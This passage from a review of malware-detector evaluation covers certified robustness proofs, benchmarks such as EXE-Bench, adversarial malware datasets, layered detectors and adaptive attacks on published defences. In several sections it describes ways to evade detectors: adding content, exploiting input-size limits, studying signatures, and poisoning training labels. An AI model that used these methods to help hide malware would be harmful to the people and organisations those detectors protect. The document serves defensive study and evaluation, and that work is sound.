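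An adaptive attacker makes this worse by choosing attacks instead of sampling them at random. Suppose a detector has a blind spot that affects one in 100,000 of the altered files a suite generates. A test of 1,000 files has about a 1% chance of hitting it. An attacker who finds the blind spot by studying the detector can exploit it successfully every time until somebody fixes it. The evasion rate is 0.001% for the tester and 100% for the attacker. Running more trials makes the first figure more precise but provides no information about the second.

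### Replacing the search with a proof

A *certificate* is a mathematical guarantee that no change of a stated kind and size can alter the classifier's verdict on a file. Let f(x) be the verdict on a file x, and let N(x) be the set of all files that the stated changes could produce from x. A certificate establishes that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in N(x). This set can contain far too many files to check one at a time. In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) calculate that more than 10⁶⁰⁶ files lie within 128 byte edits of a 10 KB file. The proof must therefore cover all of them at once, by showing that no change within the limit can move the classifier's output far enough to change the verdict.

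The guarantee covers every choice the attacker could make within N(x), including the worst. But each certificate is specific to one file. Researchers usually report *certified accuracy*, the share of test files that the classifier labels correctly and that also have a certificate of a given size. That share comes from a sample of files and may not hold for next year's malware. Goodfellow and Papernot similarly noted in 2017 that nobody can list all the inputs that will occur naturally in future.

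A certificate guarantees that a detector's answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. For example, a certificate may guarantee that a detector will keep mistaking a malicious file for a benign one. A file without a certificate isn't necessarily easy to disguise, because the proof may underestimate the detector's robustness. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower limit on robustness to the stated changes, and accuracy under attack is an upper limit.

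### Deleting or masking bytes at random

Huang and colleagues' method deletes each byte of a file independently with a fixed probability, 99.5% in the setting they recommend, and passes the remaining bytes to a MalConv-type network. It repeats this with fresh random deletions and takes a vote among the results.

The proof relies on the fact that a byte added by the attacker can influence a vote only if it survives deletion. If the attacker adds r bytes, the chance that all of them disappear is 0.995ʳ, and in that case the shortened file is one that the original could also have produced. The attacker can therefore lower the malicious share of the vote by at most 1 − 0.995ʳ. Huang and colleagues prove that the same bound holds when the attacker deletes or replaces bytes, or mixes all three operations. If μ is the malicious share for the original file, the verdict is safe as long as

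μ − (1 − 0.995ʳ) ≥ 1/2.

With 128 edits, an attacker can shift at most 47% of the vote, so detection is guaranteed only if about 97.4% of the votes on the original file are for "malicious". Even a unanimous vote guarantees detection only up to 138 edits.

Calculating μ exactly would mean classifying every possible shortened version of the file, so the software samples on the order of 1,000 versions and uses a cautious statistical estimate. The certificate therefore holds with high probability rather than certainty. The previous example of 1,000 trials used the same kind of statistics, but here the assumptions are justified because the defender's own software draws the samples.

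The model reached a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 edits. Its ordinary accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% for the same kind of network without random deletion. The median guarantee was 137 bytes, or about 0.06% of the file. The trade-off was worse on a second dataset, collected from VirusTotal, where deleting 99% of the bytes lowered ordinary accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9% and gave a median guarantee of 68 bytes. Huang and colleagues also moved the vote threshold to favour malicious files, which raised the median guarantee for those files to as much as 582 bytes on the first dataset without reducing accuracy.

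These guarantees cover every real change to a file within the limit, including changes that would break the program, but the limit is small. To show that 128 bytes matters, Huang and colleagues examined a set of rules for YARA, a tool that analysts use to match known patterns in malware, and found that fewer than 128 bytes triggered 83% of the matches. That is relevant to tools that match patterns, but attacks on neural networks commonly add thousands of bytes. In Huang and colleagues' tests, four of the six attacks produced files well beyond the distance they could certify. Random deletion often helped against these attacks anyway, but the evidence for that comes from ordinary testing, not from the guarantee.

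Random masking replaces bytes with a marker instead of deleting them. The file keeps its length, and the proof compares the original and altered files position by position. It therefore covers attackers who overwrite bytes but not those who insert or remove them. Inserting one byte at the start shifts every later byte, so the two files may differ at almost every position. Huang and colleagues found that when both methods altered the same share of bytes, deletion gave higher certified accuracy than masking at every size they compared.

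### Voting over parts of a file

Another way to limit an attacker's influence is to classify parts of a file separately and take a majority vote. *DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divides an input of up to 2 MB into equal parts, classifies each with MalConv, and treats a tie as malicious.

Suppose a file has 12 parts, of which ten vote malicious and two vote benign. An attacker who changes any three parts can flip at most three votes, which leaves a malicious majority of seven to five. Changing four parts could produce a tie, which still counts as malicious under Saha and colleagues' rule, and changing five could overturn the verdict. In general, the verdict is safe if

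m ≥ b + 2Δ,

where m and b are the numbers of malicious and benign votes and Δ is the number of parts that the attacker can reach. The 2 is there because each flipped vote both reduces one side and increases the other.

To express this in bytes, Saha and colleagues assume the attacker changes one continuous block. A block of p bytes can touch at most ⌈p/w⌉ + 1 parts, where w is the number of bytes in a part and the brackets mean rounding up. In the 12-part version, w is about 170 KB, so a block of up to about 340 KB can touch at most three parts. This is far more than random deletion can guarantee, but it holds only if the changes are next to each other. Changing five single bytes in five different parts could affect five votes, enough to put the file in the example outside the guarantee.

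Insertions cause more trouble because they shift every byte that follows. Even a small block added near the start of the file changes the contents of every later part, so it could affect all 12 votes. Saha and colleagues describe an attacker who can "modify or add" bytes in one continuous stretch, but their count of affected parts is valid only if the rest of the file stays where it was. The count therefore holds for overwriting a block but not for inserting one in the middle.

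The four-part version had an ordinary accuracy of 98.18% and a certified accuracy of 12.2% against an attacker who can reach two parts. The figures were 95.88% and 46.21% with 12 parts, and 90.24% and 53.97% with 24 parts. However, two parts of the 24-part version hold only half as many bytes as two parts of the 12-part version. Smaller parts limit the attacker's reach, but each is less likely to contain enough evidence for a reliable vote.

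Saha and colleagues also tested attacks outside their guarantee, including one that moves instructions around throughout the program, so its changes don't form a block. It evaded ordinary MalConv on 89.5% of the files and the 12-part version on 12.5%. That is a large improvement, but no proof rules out a higher evasion rate from a better version of the attack.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) deals with the insertion problem by changing how the software prepares a file. The software pads each header and section of a Windows program with zeros until it fills a whole number of parts, so new content in one section no longer shifts the boundaries of the parts in the others. If the new content fills parts of its own, it adds votes without changing any existing ones. In the example, seven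 extra benign votes would leave the result at ten to nine.

This extends the guarantee to common real changes, such as adding a section or appending data. The proof now also depends on the software correctly finding the section boundaries in a file that an attacker wrote, which is the kind of assumption Evans had in mind.

In one experiment, Gibert and colleagues attacked 500 malicious files by adding a total of 10,000 bytes at the end and in unused gaps. A version of MalConv that votes over 512-byte parts still caught 95.8% of them, and the proof guaranteed at least 95.4% against any attack of that kind and size. Together, the test and the proof show that the detection rate for these files under the worst such attack is between 95.4% and 95.8%. A ranking based on attacks, such as the one by Ponte and colleagues, can give only the upper figure.

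The guarantee weakens as the attacker adds more content. For the same detector, certified accuracy was 94.94% when the added content equalled 10% of the file's size, 85.57% at 50%, and 43.06% at 90%. It fell to zero at 100%, because there are then as many new parts as old ones, and the new parts can outvote the old even when the old all agree. Gimenez and colleagues object to such size limits in general, since malware authors have little reason to keep the change small. The attack by Demetrio and colleagues that added 700 KB on average would more than double any file smaller than that, and Gibert and colleagues tested only files up to 1 MB.

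### A guarantee about numbers instead of files

A certificate can also apply to the list of features that a detector reads, in which case someone still has to connect it to real files. Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, use a tree model that reads 2,381 numbers describing a Windows program. Their software sorts the numbers into groups of about 50, sets some groups to zero at random, adds noise to some of the remaining numbers, and classifies the result. It does this 50 times for each file and takes a majority vote. From the vote they calculate a radius,

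R = σ Φ⁻¹(q),

where σ is the noise level, q is a cautious estimate of the majority's share of the vote, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. They state that no change to the list smaller than R can alter the verdict. In their worked example, 90 of 100 votes are malicious and R is about 0.23.

This radius is a distance between two lists of numbers, and Giri and colleagues don't translate it into bytes, added sections or any other change an attacker would make. If the list records the file's size in bytes, adding a single byte changes that entry by 1, which is more than 0.23.

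The formula also doesn't establish a guarantee for this procedure, even for lists, because it comes from earlier work by Cohen and colleagues in which every input number receives random noise. In the training settings that Giri and colleagues describe, a given number is neither given noise nor set to zero in about seven rounds out of ten. A decision tree can change its answer when one number crosses a cut-off, so a change far smaller than R to a number just above the cut-off could flip most of the votes.

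The tests on real files are no more informative. Giri and colleagues used a tool that rewrites a program's instructions while preserving what it does. The rewriting had no visible effect on their undefended detector, which caught 99.80% of the rewritten malware and 99.77% of the malware in the ordinary test set. A difference appeared only when they also disturbed the feature lists directly. With 10% of the groups disturbed, the undefended model caught 94.77% and the defended one 99.86%. These figures show damage from disturbing the feature lists, although Giri and colleagues conclude that rewriting significantly degrades ordinary detectors.

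### Detectors whose suspicion never falls

A *monotone* detector's guarantee has no size limit. Adding content to a file can raise its score or leave it unchanged but never lower it, so a flagged file stays flagged however much content an attacker adds.

Gimenez and colleagues prove that two conditions are enough for this: the attacker's permitted changes never lower any feature, and the classifier's score never falls when a feature rises. If φ(x) is the list of features and s is the score, every permitted alteration x′ satisfies φ(x′) ≥ φ(x) and therefore s(φ(x′)) ≥ s(φ(x)), however many changes the attacker makes.

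The first condition is easy to break. Suppose a program uses 20 functions, ten of them suspicious. Adding 80 harmless functions leaves the *number* of suspicious functions at ten but reduces their *share* from 50% to 10%, so the attack can fool a detector that relies on the share but not one that relies on the number. The widely used EMBER features include shares, such as how often each byte value occurs. Gimenez and colleagues made only the classifier monotone, training a monotone network on EMBER features, and this made it easier to evade. It withstood all eight attacks on 71.5% of the files, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network.

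Gimenez and colleagues hand-picked 40 features that an attacker without the malware's source code should find hard to reduce. With these features, the monotone network was the one with both a proof and a perfect test score, but it was a poor detector. It ranked a random malicious file above a random benign one 69.0% of the time, compared with 89.9% for the ordinary network and 50% for guessing. A monotone detector can't treat anything in a file as evidence that the file is benign, because an attacker could add the same thing, so it loses much useful evidence.

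Restricting only some of a network's layers to non-negative weights doesn't provide partial protection. Saha and colleagues tested a version of MalConv with no negative weights in its last layer, a design that researchers had proposed as a defence. White-box attacks that changed header fields evaded it on 58.5% of the files, compared with 26.5% for ordinary MalConv. These attacks replace values instead of only adding content, and the outputs of the earlier, unrestricted layers could still rise or fall in response.

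Gimenez and colleagues also prove the converse, that any detector that resists a given set of changes can be rewritten as a monotone detector with suitably transformed features. The proof builds the transformation from the robust detector, so it gives no way to find the transformation without already having such a detector. Their practical system, ERDALT, is meant to learn a transformation from 1,033 examples of attacks. On EMBER features it resisted the attacks on 96.0% of the files and scored 93.0% on the ranking measure. But its guarantee applies only if the training examples include every effect the attacker's changes can have on the features. Gimenez and colleagues therefore call it "empirically" robust, and the 96.0% is a test result rather than a guarantee.

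Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, reduce the loss of accuracy with an Android malware detector called MalSets. It starts from a set of text strings that software extracts from an app, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls. A text encoder and a small network turn each string into 200 values. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps only the largest value that any string produced, and the final score is a weighted sum of these maxima with no negative weights. A new string can exceed an existing maximum or fail to, but it can't reduce one. For an app with strings S and added strings A,

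rⱼ(S ∪ A) = max(rⱼ(S), rⱼ(A)) ≥ rⱼ(S),

where rⱼ is the maximum at position j. Since no weight is negative, the score can't fall either. The encoder accepts any string, including ones that first appeared after training, whereas earlier monotone detectors ignored everything outside a fixed vocabulary.

Herzog and colleagues trained MalSets on Google Play apps from 2021 and tested it on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, updating it every month with 400 newly labelled apps. They ran five attacks that inserted up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps into each malicious one, ranging from blind random additions to a white-box attack adapted to MalSets' design. None evaded MalSets. The white-box attack did evade an otherwise identical detector that lacked the restriction on weights, succeeding with 96.5% of the malware that detector had caught before the attack.

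The restriction lowered F1 from 48.1% to 38.4% when nobody was attacking. That is a substantial loss, but a monotone tree model scored only 23.9% on the same test. MalSets scored higher than the unrestricted detector when an attacker altered every malicious app and the altered apps also entered the monthly updates. Its score stayed at 38.4%, while the unrestricted detector fell to 36.7% or 30.3%, depending on the strength of the attack. Whether the restriction is worthwhile therefore depends partly on how much of the malware has been altered to evade detection, which can't be determined from either the proof or the test.

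The proof already rules out evasion by attacks that only add strings, so finding no evasions in the experiment adds little to it. The experiment mainly checks that the software implements the design correctly. The attacks worked from a record of which strings each piece of code would add, so the experiment didn't depend on rebuilding and running every altered app.

Even so, the guarantee does extend to real apps, however much an attacker alters them, as long as the extraction software can still find all the original strings. It doesn't cover attackers who remove or disguise strings, which Herzog and colleagues acknowledge is feasible but exclude from their threat model. For instance, renaming a component removes one string and adds another, and the score can fall if the old string supplied one of the maxima. The guarantee also applies only to apps that MalSets detects in their original form,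 so attackers don't need to alter malware that it already misses.

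## Laboratory benchmarks that rank detectors under the same attacks

A certificate covers only specified changes, so a broader comparison of detectors still requires attacking them all in the same way. Ponte and colleagues did this for 30 Windows malware detectors in *EXE-Bench*, released in July 2026. The benchmark combines the detectors' results under attack with their accuracy on ordinary files, accuracy on newer files and speed to produce one ranking.

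### Thirty detectors and three kinds of change

Ponte and colleagues used the same 749,986 labelled files for every detector, which were all they could still retrieve from EMBER's 2017 data. They trained on 80% of the files, used 10% to decide when to stop training, and tested on the remaining 10%.

One detector is a tree model that uses EMBER's features. Four are neural networks that read a file's raw bytes, up to 2 MB for MalConv, about 500 KB for AvastConv and NGramConv, and about 100 KB for BBDnn. Another network, ResNet18, treats the file as a greyscale image of 256 by 256 pixels. The remaining 24 are versions of the four byte-reading networks adapted to provide robustness certificates, either by deleting or masking bytes at random or by voting over parts of the file.

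To attack the detectors, Ponte and colleagues modified 5,000 unpacked programs from the test files, using three kinds of change that don't affect what a program does. The first replaces the contents of an old header that Windows keeps for compatibility. The second inserts up to 4,096 bytes between the headers and the body of the program. The third adds sections copied from harmless programs, sometimes megabytes in total. The first two come from *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020), a survey of practical attacks on Windows malware detectors.

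In these black-box attacks, a search program produces ten variants of a file at a time and uses the target detector's scores to guide the next round, with a limit of 500 queries. Ponte and colleagues saved every altered file, whether or not it had fooled its target, and ran it through the other detectors as a transfer attack. The tree model and the five ordinary networks were therefore tested against both attacks optimised for them and transfer attacks, while the 24 certified detectors were tested only against transfer attacks.

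### What the score measures

The overall score is a plain average,

S = (P + T + R + I) / 4.

P is the F1 score on the ordinary test files. T is the F1 score on files dated from January 2019 to April 2022, averaged over successive periods, with more weight for periods with more files. I measures speed as e⁻ᵗ, where t is the average number of seconds the detector needs per file without a graphics processor. A detector that takes a tenth of a second gets 0.90, and one that takes three seconds gets 0.05.

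R, the robustness score, starts from a detection rate at each attack budget ε:

DR(ε) = (1/|A|) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ′) = malicious and d(xᵢ, xᵢ′) ≤ ε].

Here A is the set of altered files, xᵢ′ is a file in A, xᵢ is its original, and d is the edit distance between the two. R is the area under this curve divided by ε_max, the largest edit distance in the whole benchmark, so R lies between 0 and 1.

The formula divides by the number of altered files, not by the number of original programs or the number that the detector caught before the attack. If an attacker makes ten versions of one program and only one evades detection, the detector is credited with nine catches out of ten, even though the attacker has succeeded in getting that program past it. Files that the detector would have missed without any alteration also lower its robustness score, so R mixes weakness under attack with ordinary misses.

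The formula has another odd property. Exchanging the sum and the integral gives

R = (1/|A|) Σ (1 − dᵢ/ε_max), summed over the altered files that the detector catches.

A detector therefore gets almost full credit for catching a lightly altered file and none for catching the most heavily altered one. Even a detector that caught everything would score less than 1, whereas Ponte and colleagues describe 1 as the score of a robust detector. Their description fits better if the divisor at each budget counts only the files altered within that budget. In that version, megabyte-sized attacks have the most influence on R. If the largest change were 4 MB, changes of up to 4 KB would cover about a thousandth of the horizontal axis. Anyone relying on small differences in R would need to check the published code to see which version produced the ranking.

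### The results

The table gives the scores for eight of the 30 detectors.

| Detector | Overall | Ordinary files | Newer files | Robustness | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree model on EMBER features | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| BBDnn | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| BBDnn, voting over fixed-size parts | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| MalConv | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
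| NGramConv | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| MalConv, voting over fixed-size parts | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| ResNet18 (image) | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| BBDnn, random deletion | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 |

The tree model ranked first on every measure except speed. Ponte and colleagues conclude that features designed by experts still work better than learning from raw bytes, at least with about 600,000 training files. ResNet18 had the widest gap between accuracy on ordinary files and robustness, and even the two smallest kinds of change defeated it.

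The tree model's robustness score is only 0.01 higher than BBDnn's. It does better against most changes but falls behind BBDnn once an attacker has added a few megabytes.

The overall ranking also depends heavily on the weight given to speed, which makes up a quarter of the score. Without speed, BBDnn with random deletion rises from 22nd place to fourth. It needs about three seconds per file, which is a serious problem on a laptop but may be acceptable on a mail server. Ponte and colleagues provide an online dashboard where users can change the weights. For a buyer mainly worried about evasion, the robustness column is more useful than the overall score.

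False alarms can inflate the robustness scores. Ponte and colleagues set the ordinary detectors to a false positive rate of 1%, but let the certified ones decide by majority vote, because adjusting them might have invalidated their certificates. About 53% of the collection is malicious, so a program that flagged every file would have an F1 score of about 0.70 and the highest possible robustness score. The version of BBDnn with random masking had an F1 score of 0.67 and came third for robustness, at 0.62. The ranking doesn't list false positive rates, so readers can't tell how much of that robustness comes from calling too many files malicious.

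### A network that reads only the start of a file

Ponte and colleagues suggest that BBDnn's high robustness score may come from its limit on input size. The network reads only about the first 100 KB of a file, and much of the content that the attacks add may fall outside that range, where it can't affect the network's output.

The other scores fit this explanation. All seven versions of BBDnn scored at least 0.45 for robustness, while none of the 22 other networks scored above 0.19. But BBDnn also differs from them in design, which could account for the gap instead. Retraining MalConv with a 100 KB limit, and BBDnn with a 2 MB limit, would separate the effect of the limit from that of the design.

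An adaptive attacker could exploit the same limit by putting malicious content in a part of the file that the detector doesn't read. In *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection*, Raff, Fleshman and colleagues (2020) warned that such limits make evasion easy, citing the 100 KB network as one example. They redesigned MalConv to read files of any length. *Transformers for End-to-End InfoSec Tasks* (2022) acknowledges the same weakness in its own detector, which reads only 4,096 bytes. Neither paper measured how often such an attack would succeed. All three families of change in EXE-Bench add or replace content and leave the malicious part in the file, so they don't deliberately test for this weakness. BBDnn's score of 0.79 is evidence that it resists added content, but a defence-aware attacker would have no reason to rely on it.

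A vendor could also exploit the choice of attacks. *Adversarial EXEmples* points out that a defender can filter out both of the smaller changes before the file reaches the classifier. A product with such a filter would do better on two of the benchmark's three families, although its model would be no more robust.

### Certified detectors and direct attacks

The certified detectors faced only transfer attacks, so their robustness scores are best read as upper limits. The finding that most of them resist transfer attacks poorly is reliable, since direct attacks could only have lowered their scores, but their ranking is less certain.

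Gibert and colleagues got different results when they attacked detectors directly. They added content from harmless programs to 500 malicious files, searching separately for additions that would evade each detector. Detection fell from 94.2% to 26.2% for ordinary MalConv and from 97.6% to 24.2% for a version with random masking, but only from 96.8% to 96.2% for a version that votes over 512-byte parts. When they combined several kinds of change in one attack, the voting version still caught 85.2% of the files, compared with 33.0% for ordinary MalConv.

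In EXE-Bench, by contrast, MalConv with voting over fixed-size parts scored lower for robustness than ordinary MalConv, 0.11 against 0.18. Transfer attacks can't explain this, because they should have helped the voting version. The amount of added content is a more likely reason. Gibert and colleagues capped it, while Ponte and colleagues switched off the part of the search that penalises large additions, and voting fails once the added parts outnumber the original ones. The training data and the size of the parts may also have mattered. A test with a cap will therefore favour voting detectors, but an attacker who learns that a product votes over parts has good reason to exceed the cap.

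### What the missing detectors and attacks could change

Ponte and colleagues left out *adversarial training*, in which developers add altered malicious files, correctly labelled, to the training data. The fastest published method they found took 5.7 days to make three passes over fewer than 300,000 files, and their own training set was twice that size. This is a significant gap because adversarial training is one of the few defences against evasion that have repeatedly worked in tests.

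If the benchmark included these detectors, one trained on the benchmark's own attacks could score well without resisting others. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested this in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, using a Windows malware detector designed for monthly updates. One attack, which rewrites parts of a program while preserving its function, evaded the original detector 13% of the time. Training on files from that attack cut its success to 5% or 3%, depending on the version. A white-box attack on the numbers the detector reads, which doesn't produce working programs, succeeded every time both before and after this training. Training against the white-box attack did not consistently protect against the program-rewriting attack.

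In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between two attacks that produce realistic changes. They compared attacks on seven Android malware detectors. Every attack had the same set of permitted changes, which were pieces of code taken from harmless apps, so the attacks differed only in how they chose among these pieces. A detector trained against an older attack was more than five times as vulnerable to their new attack as one trained against the new attack itself. The protection also weakened when the attacker gained pieces of code that the defender hadn't used in training.

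The main result matters for every benchmark that uses a fixed list of search methods. The new attack learns from experience which changes to make and when to query the detector, and it receives only the detector's verdicts, not its scores. It succeeded 78.8% of the time on average, a relative improvement of 20.9% to 39.2% over earlier attacks, which implies that those succeeded roughly 57% to 65% of the time. The detectors and the permitted changes were the same, so a benchmark built before this attack would have made all seven detectors look more robust than they were.

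EXE-Bench uses one search method throughout. Ponte and colleagues left out some known attacks because those attacks require expensive commercial software or sometimes corrupt the program. These are reasonable grounds for a public benchmark, which has to be affordable and must not count broken files as successes. But a criminal group may already own the software, and it can discard any corrupted files. Ponte and colleagues acknowledge that some detectors may be weak against attacks the benchmark omits, and they plan to add more attacks.

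### Replaying ready-made malware

In May 2026, David Košťál and Martin Jureček released a large fixed set of altered malware samples, described in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*. They ran five attack tools, one of them in two configurations, on malware from public collections. They kept at most one altered version of each file, usually the one that the 2018 EMBER tree model scored as least malicious. This left 44,347 altered files labelled by malware family and 33,596 labelled by type, such as ransomware or spyware.

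The family set evaded that EMBER model 98.35% of the time and the type set 92.20%, but these figures cover only files that the model had caught before the attack. In the family set, it had caught 18,750 of the 44,607 originals, and 18,441 of those then evaded it. In the type set, it had caught 25,204 of 34,327, and 23,239 of those evaded it. The model would miss 92.5% of the files in the finished family set, but much of that has nothing to do with the attacks, because it had already missed 57.9% of the originals.

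The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. Suppose detector A catches 90 of 100 malicious files and an attack gets 30 of them through, while detector B catches 60 and the attack gets 12 through. B looks more robust because the attack succeeds on only 20% of the files it had caught, compared with 33% for A, but A still catches 60 files under attack and B only 48. Li and colleagues deal with this by attacking only the malware that every detector in the comparison catches beforehand. All the detectors are then tested on the same files, but the least sensitive one determines which files remain, and these tend to be the most obvious malware. In their experiments, the shared set contained between 54 and 541 files, depending on the month and the false positive rate.

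Another reason for the high evasion rates is that Košťál and Jureček mostly chose the version of each file that best fooled EMBER. This is a fair test of EMBER, since an attacker would also use the best version available. It is less fair to other detectors, because a product that resembles EMBER will tend to look worse on these files than an equally weak product that works differently.

Košťál and Jureček trained two new tree models on the same public malware collection, one for each set. The altered files evaded the new models 26.1% and 72.9% of the time. The researchers think the lower figure partly reflects the small number of malware families and the many near-identical samples in that set. Most of the leading antivirus products they tried also resisted the files well, as did the newer EMBER2024 model. These results don't show that those detectors would withstand an attack optimised against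 them. On Android detectors, McFadden and colleagues compared replaying attack files prepared on a substitute model with running a method learned on the substitute afresh against the target. The fresh runs had an 82% higher success rate in relative terms.

Košťál and Jureček also didn't check whether the altered programs still worked. They acknowledge that some may be faulty, so their evasion figures may include broken files.

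A fixed sample set can still expose products that fail against attack tools already in circulation, at least until vendors train on the files. Košťál and Jureček found that adding correctly labelled altered files to the training data generally reduced evasion. Such training does improve the product, but it makes the same sample set a less reliable test of how the product will handle attacks it hasn't seen.

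Altered files mislabelled as benign had the opposite effect, raising evasion from 26.1% to 92.8% when they made up just 0.5% of the family model's training data. The model's F1 score on ordinary files stayed at 0.996, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the damage.

### A detector made of several layers

Commercial antivirus products seldom depend on a single model, so a ranking of individual detectors may not apply to them. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (September 2026), Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues studied this with OBELISK, a detector they designed to resemble commercial products. OBELISK first checks a file against 236 public signatures and a list of known harmless files. A tree model using EMBER features examines the remaining files. If necessary, OBELISK then runs the file in an emulator, and a neural network analyses its behaviour.

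They compared 37 versions of this system. The slowest sends every file to the emulator unless a signature, the list of harmless files or the tree model has already classified it, and it takes at least four seconds per file on average. The others also skip the emulator when the tree model classifies a file as benign with high confidence, which makes most of them about ten times faster.

The attacks added content to 700 malicious files. The attacker was assumed to know nothing about the system's components, only the signatures, only the tree model, or both the signatures and the tree model. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues counted a file as evading detection if any available attack succeeded on it, which is stricter than the averaging in EXE-Bench.

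In the slowest system, the signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker didn't know them and about 25% when the attacker did. These figures cover only the signature layer, and later layers can still catch what it misses. Even so, tests that treat every layer as secret may overstate a product's security, because products often store their signatures on the customer's computer, where an attacker can study them.

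The ranking of the systems varied less across the four assumptions about what the attacker knows than the performance of their individual layers did. The slowest system was the most robust, or tied for first, under almost all of them. This is some evidence that a laboratory ranking can hold when the attacker's knowledge changes, although all four attackers used the same two kinds of modification. The fast systems gave up some protection because a file that the tree model misclassified as benign could skip the emulator. One of the fastest caught about 96% of ordinary malware at a false positive rate of about 1%, but its final layer stopped almost none of the attacks that got past the first two. That layer was trained on only 3,373 emulator reports, compared with 67,611 for the slowest system. A buyer who compared these two systems only on ordinary malware would have had little reason to choose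 the slower one.

Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues describe their robustness figures as upper limits. They optimised the attacks against a substitute or the early layers, then tested the resulting files on the whole system. None of the attacks targeted the emulator stage. Searching against the whole system would have meant waiting for the emulator after each query. At the roughly eight seconds they report per emulation, 500 queries would take a little over an hour per file. That is too slow for a study of 37 systems and hundreds of files, but an attacker who needs to hide only one file could wait that long.

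## Defences that passed standard attacks and were then attacked again

A benchmark that runs the same search against 30 detectors can't show how well one of them would resist an attacker who had spent a week studying it. Researchers have tested image classifiers against this kind of attacker many times. One team publishes a defence that withstood the standard attacks, then another team works out how it operates and attacks it again. The difference between the two results is the most direct evidence on whether a standard suite can substitute for an adaptive attacker.

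Few people have a reason to attack an image classifier, while malware authors have to get past detectors to make money. Rosenberg and colleagues say that most researchers still work on images because image recognition is popular and a complete attack is much easier to carry out on a picture than on a program. The image studies report *robust accuracy*, the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. This corresponds to a malware detector's detection rate under attack.

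### Thirty-two defences attacked again

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for spotting altered pictures so that the classifier can reject them. They considered an attacker who doesn't know that the detector exists, one who knows its design but not its trained parameters, and one who knows everything. Even against the attacker who didn't know about the detector, six methods did much worse than their inventors had believed. Against the fully informed attacker, five methods added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures.

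Three of the ten methods use a second neural network to recognise altered pictures, and two of these are very similar. Carlini and Wagner trained those two on a strong attack and then ran the same attack on new images of handwritten digits. The networks caught about 98% of the altered images. When Carlini and Wagner adapted the attack to account for the networks, it succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed against an unprotected classifier.

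Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defences from one year's papers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. These were all the accepted defences whose papers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, so the result doesn't depend on picking easy targets. Their attacks defeated six completely and one partly. The other two were both forms of adversarial training.

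Defences kept failing even after inventors tried harder to break their own work. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of new defences whose inventors had tested them with purpose-built attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defences with well-known techniques and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. Inventors had often borrowed an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

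Across the three studies, new attacks defeated or weakened 30 of the 32 defences. This proportion can't be taken as a general failure rate, because Tramèr and colleagues chose their defences to illustrate a variety of ideas. Nicholas Carlini worked on all three studies, so the results reflect what unusually experienced attackers can do with full knowledge of the model. A criminal who sees only a commercial product's answers has much less information. Even so, the inventors' own tests were seldom a good guide to how a defence would perform against someone who had studied it.

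### Why the first tests gave the wrong answer

Many of the attacks failed because the gradient that guides a white-box search was missing or misleading. Seven of the nine ICLR defences made the gradient useless without making the classifier much harder to fool. Some included a processing step that has no gradient, some added randomness so that the gradient changed each time it was computed, and some chained together so many calculations that the gradient vanished or grew out of control. The paper introducing one randomised defence dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally *impossible*". Athalye and colleagues ran an attack that accounted for the randomness, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

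A small calculation shows how easily the signal can disappear. Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels, and its output for the right label is higher by m. It then gives the right label a probability of

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ),

and the signal that the usual search follows is proportional to 1 − p. With m = 5, 1 − p is about 0.007, which is small but usable. Multiplying both outputs by ten leaves every verdict unchanged but raises m to 50, and 1 − p falls to about 2 × 10⁻²², which a computer normally rounds to zero. The search then has nowhere to go, and the classifier looks perfectly robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published model. Dividing its outputs by a constant was enough to make the attack work far better.

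Other attacks had a good signal but optimised the wrong objective. One defence in the 2020 study used a separate detector for each possible label. To get past it, an altered picture only has to satisfy the detector for the label the classifier assigns. The inventors' attack tried to satisfy the detectors for all the wrong labels at once, which used up its budget on unnecessary changes. Tramèr and colleagues corrected the attack, and robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% for one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% for another. They had expected this defence to hold because its inventors "seemed to have done everything right".

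Experts who know how a defence works can also choose the wrong objective for their attack, which can make the attack weak. Carlini and Wagner's first attack designed for one detector failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the altered pictures. They worked out why the search was performing poorly, changed its objective, and got 98% of the pictures through. Had they stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the detector resisted a defence-aware attack.

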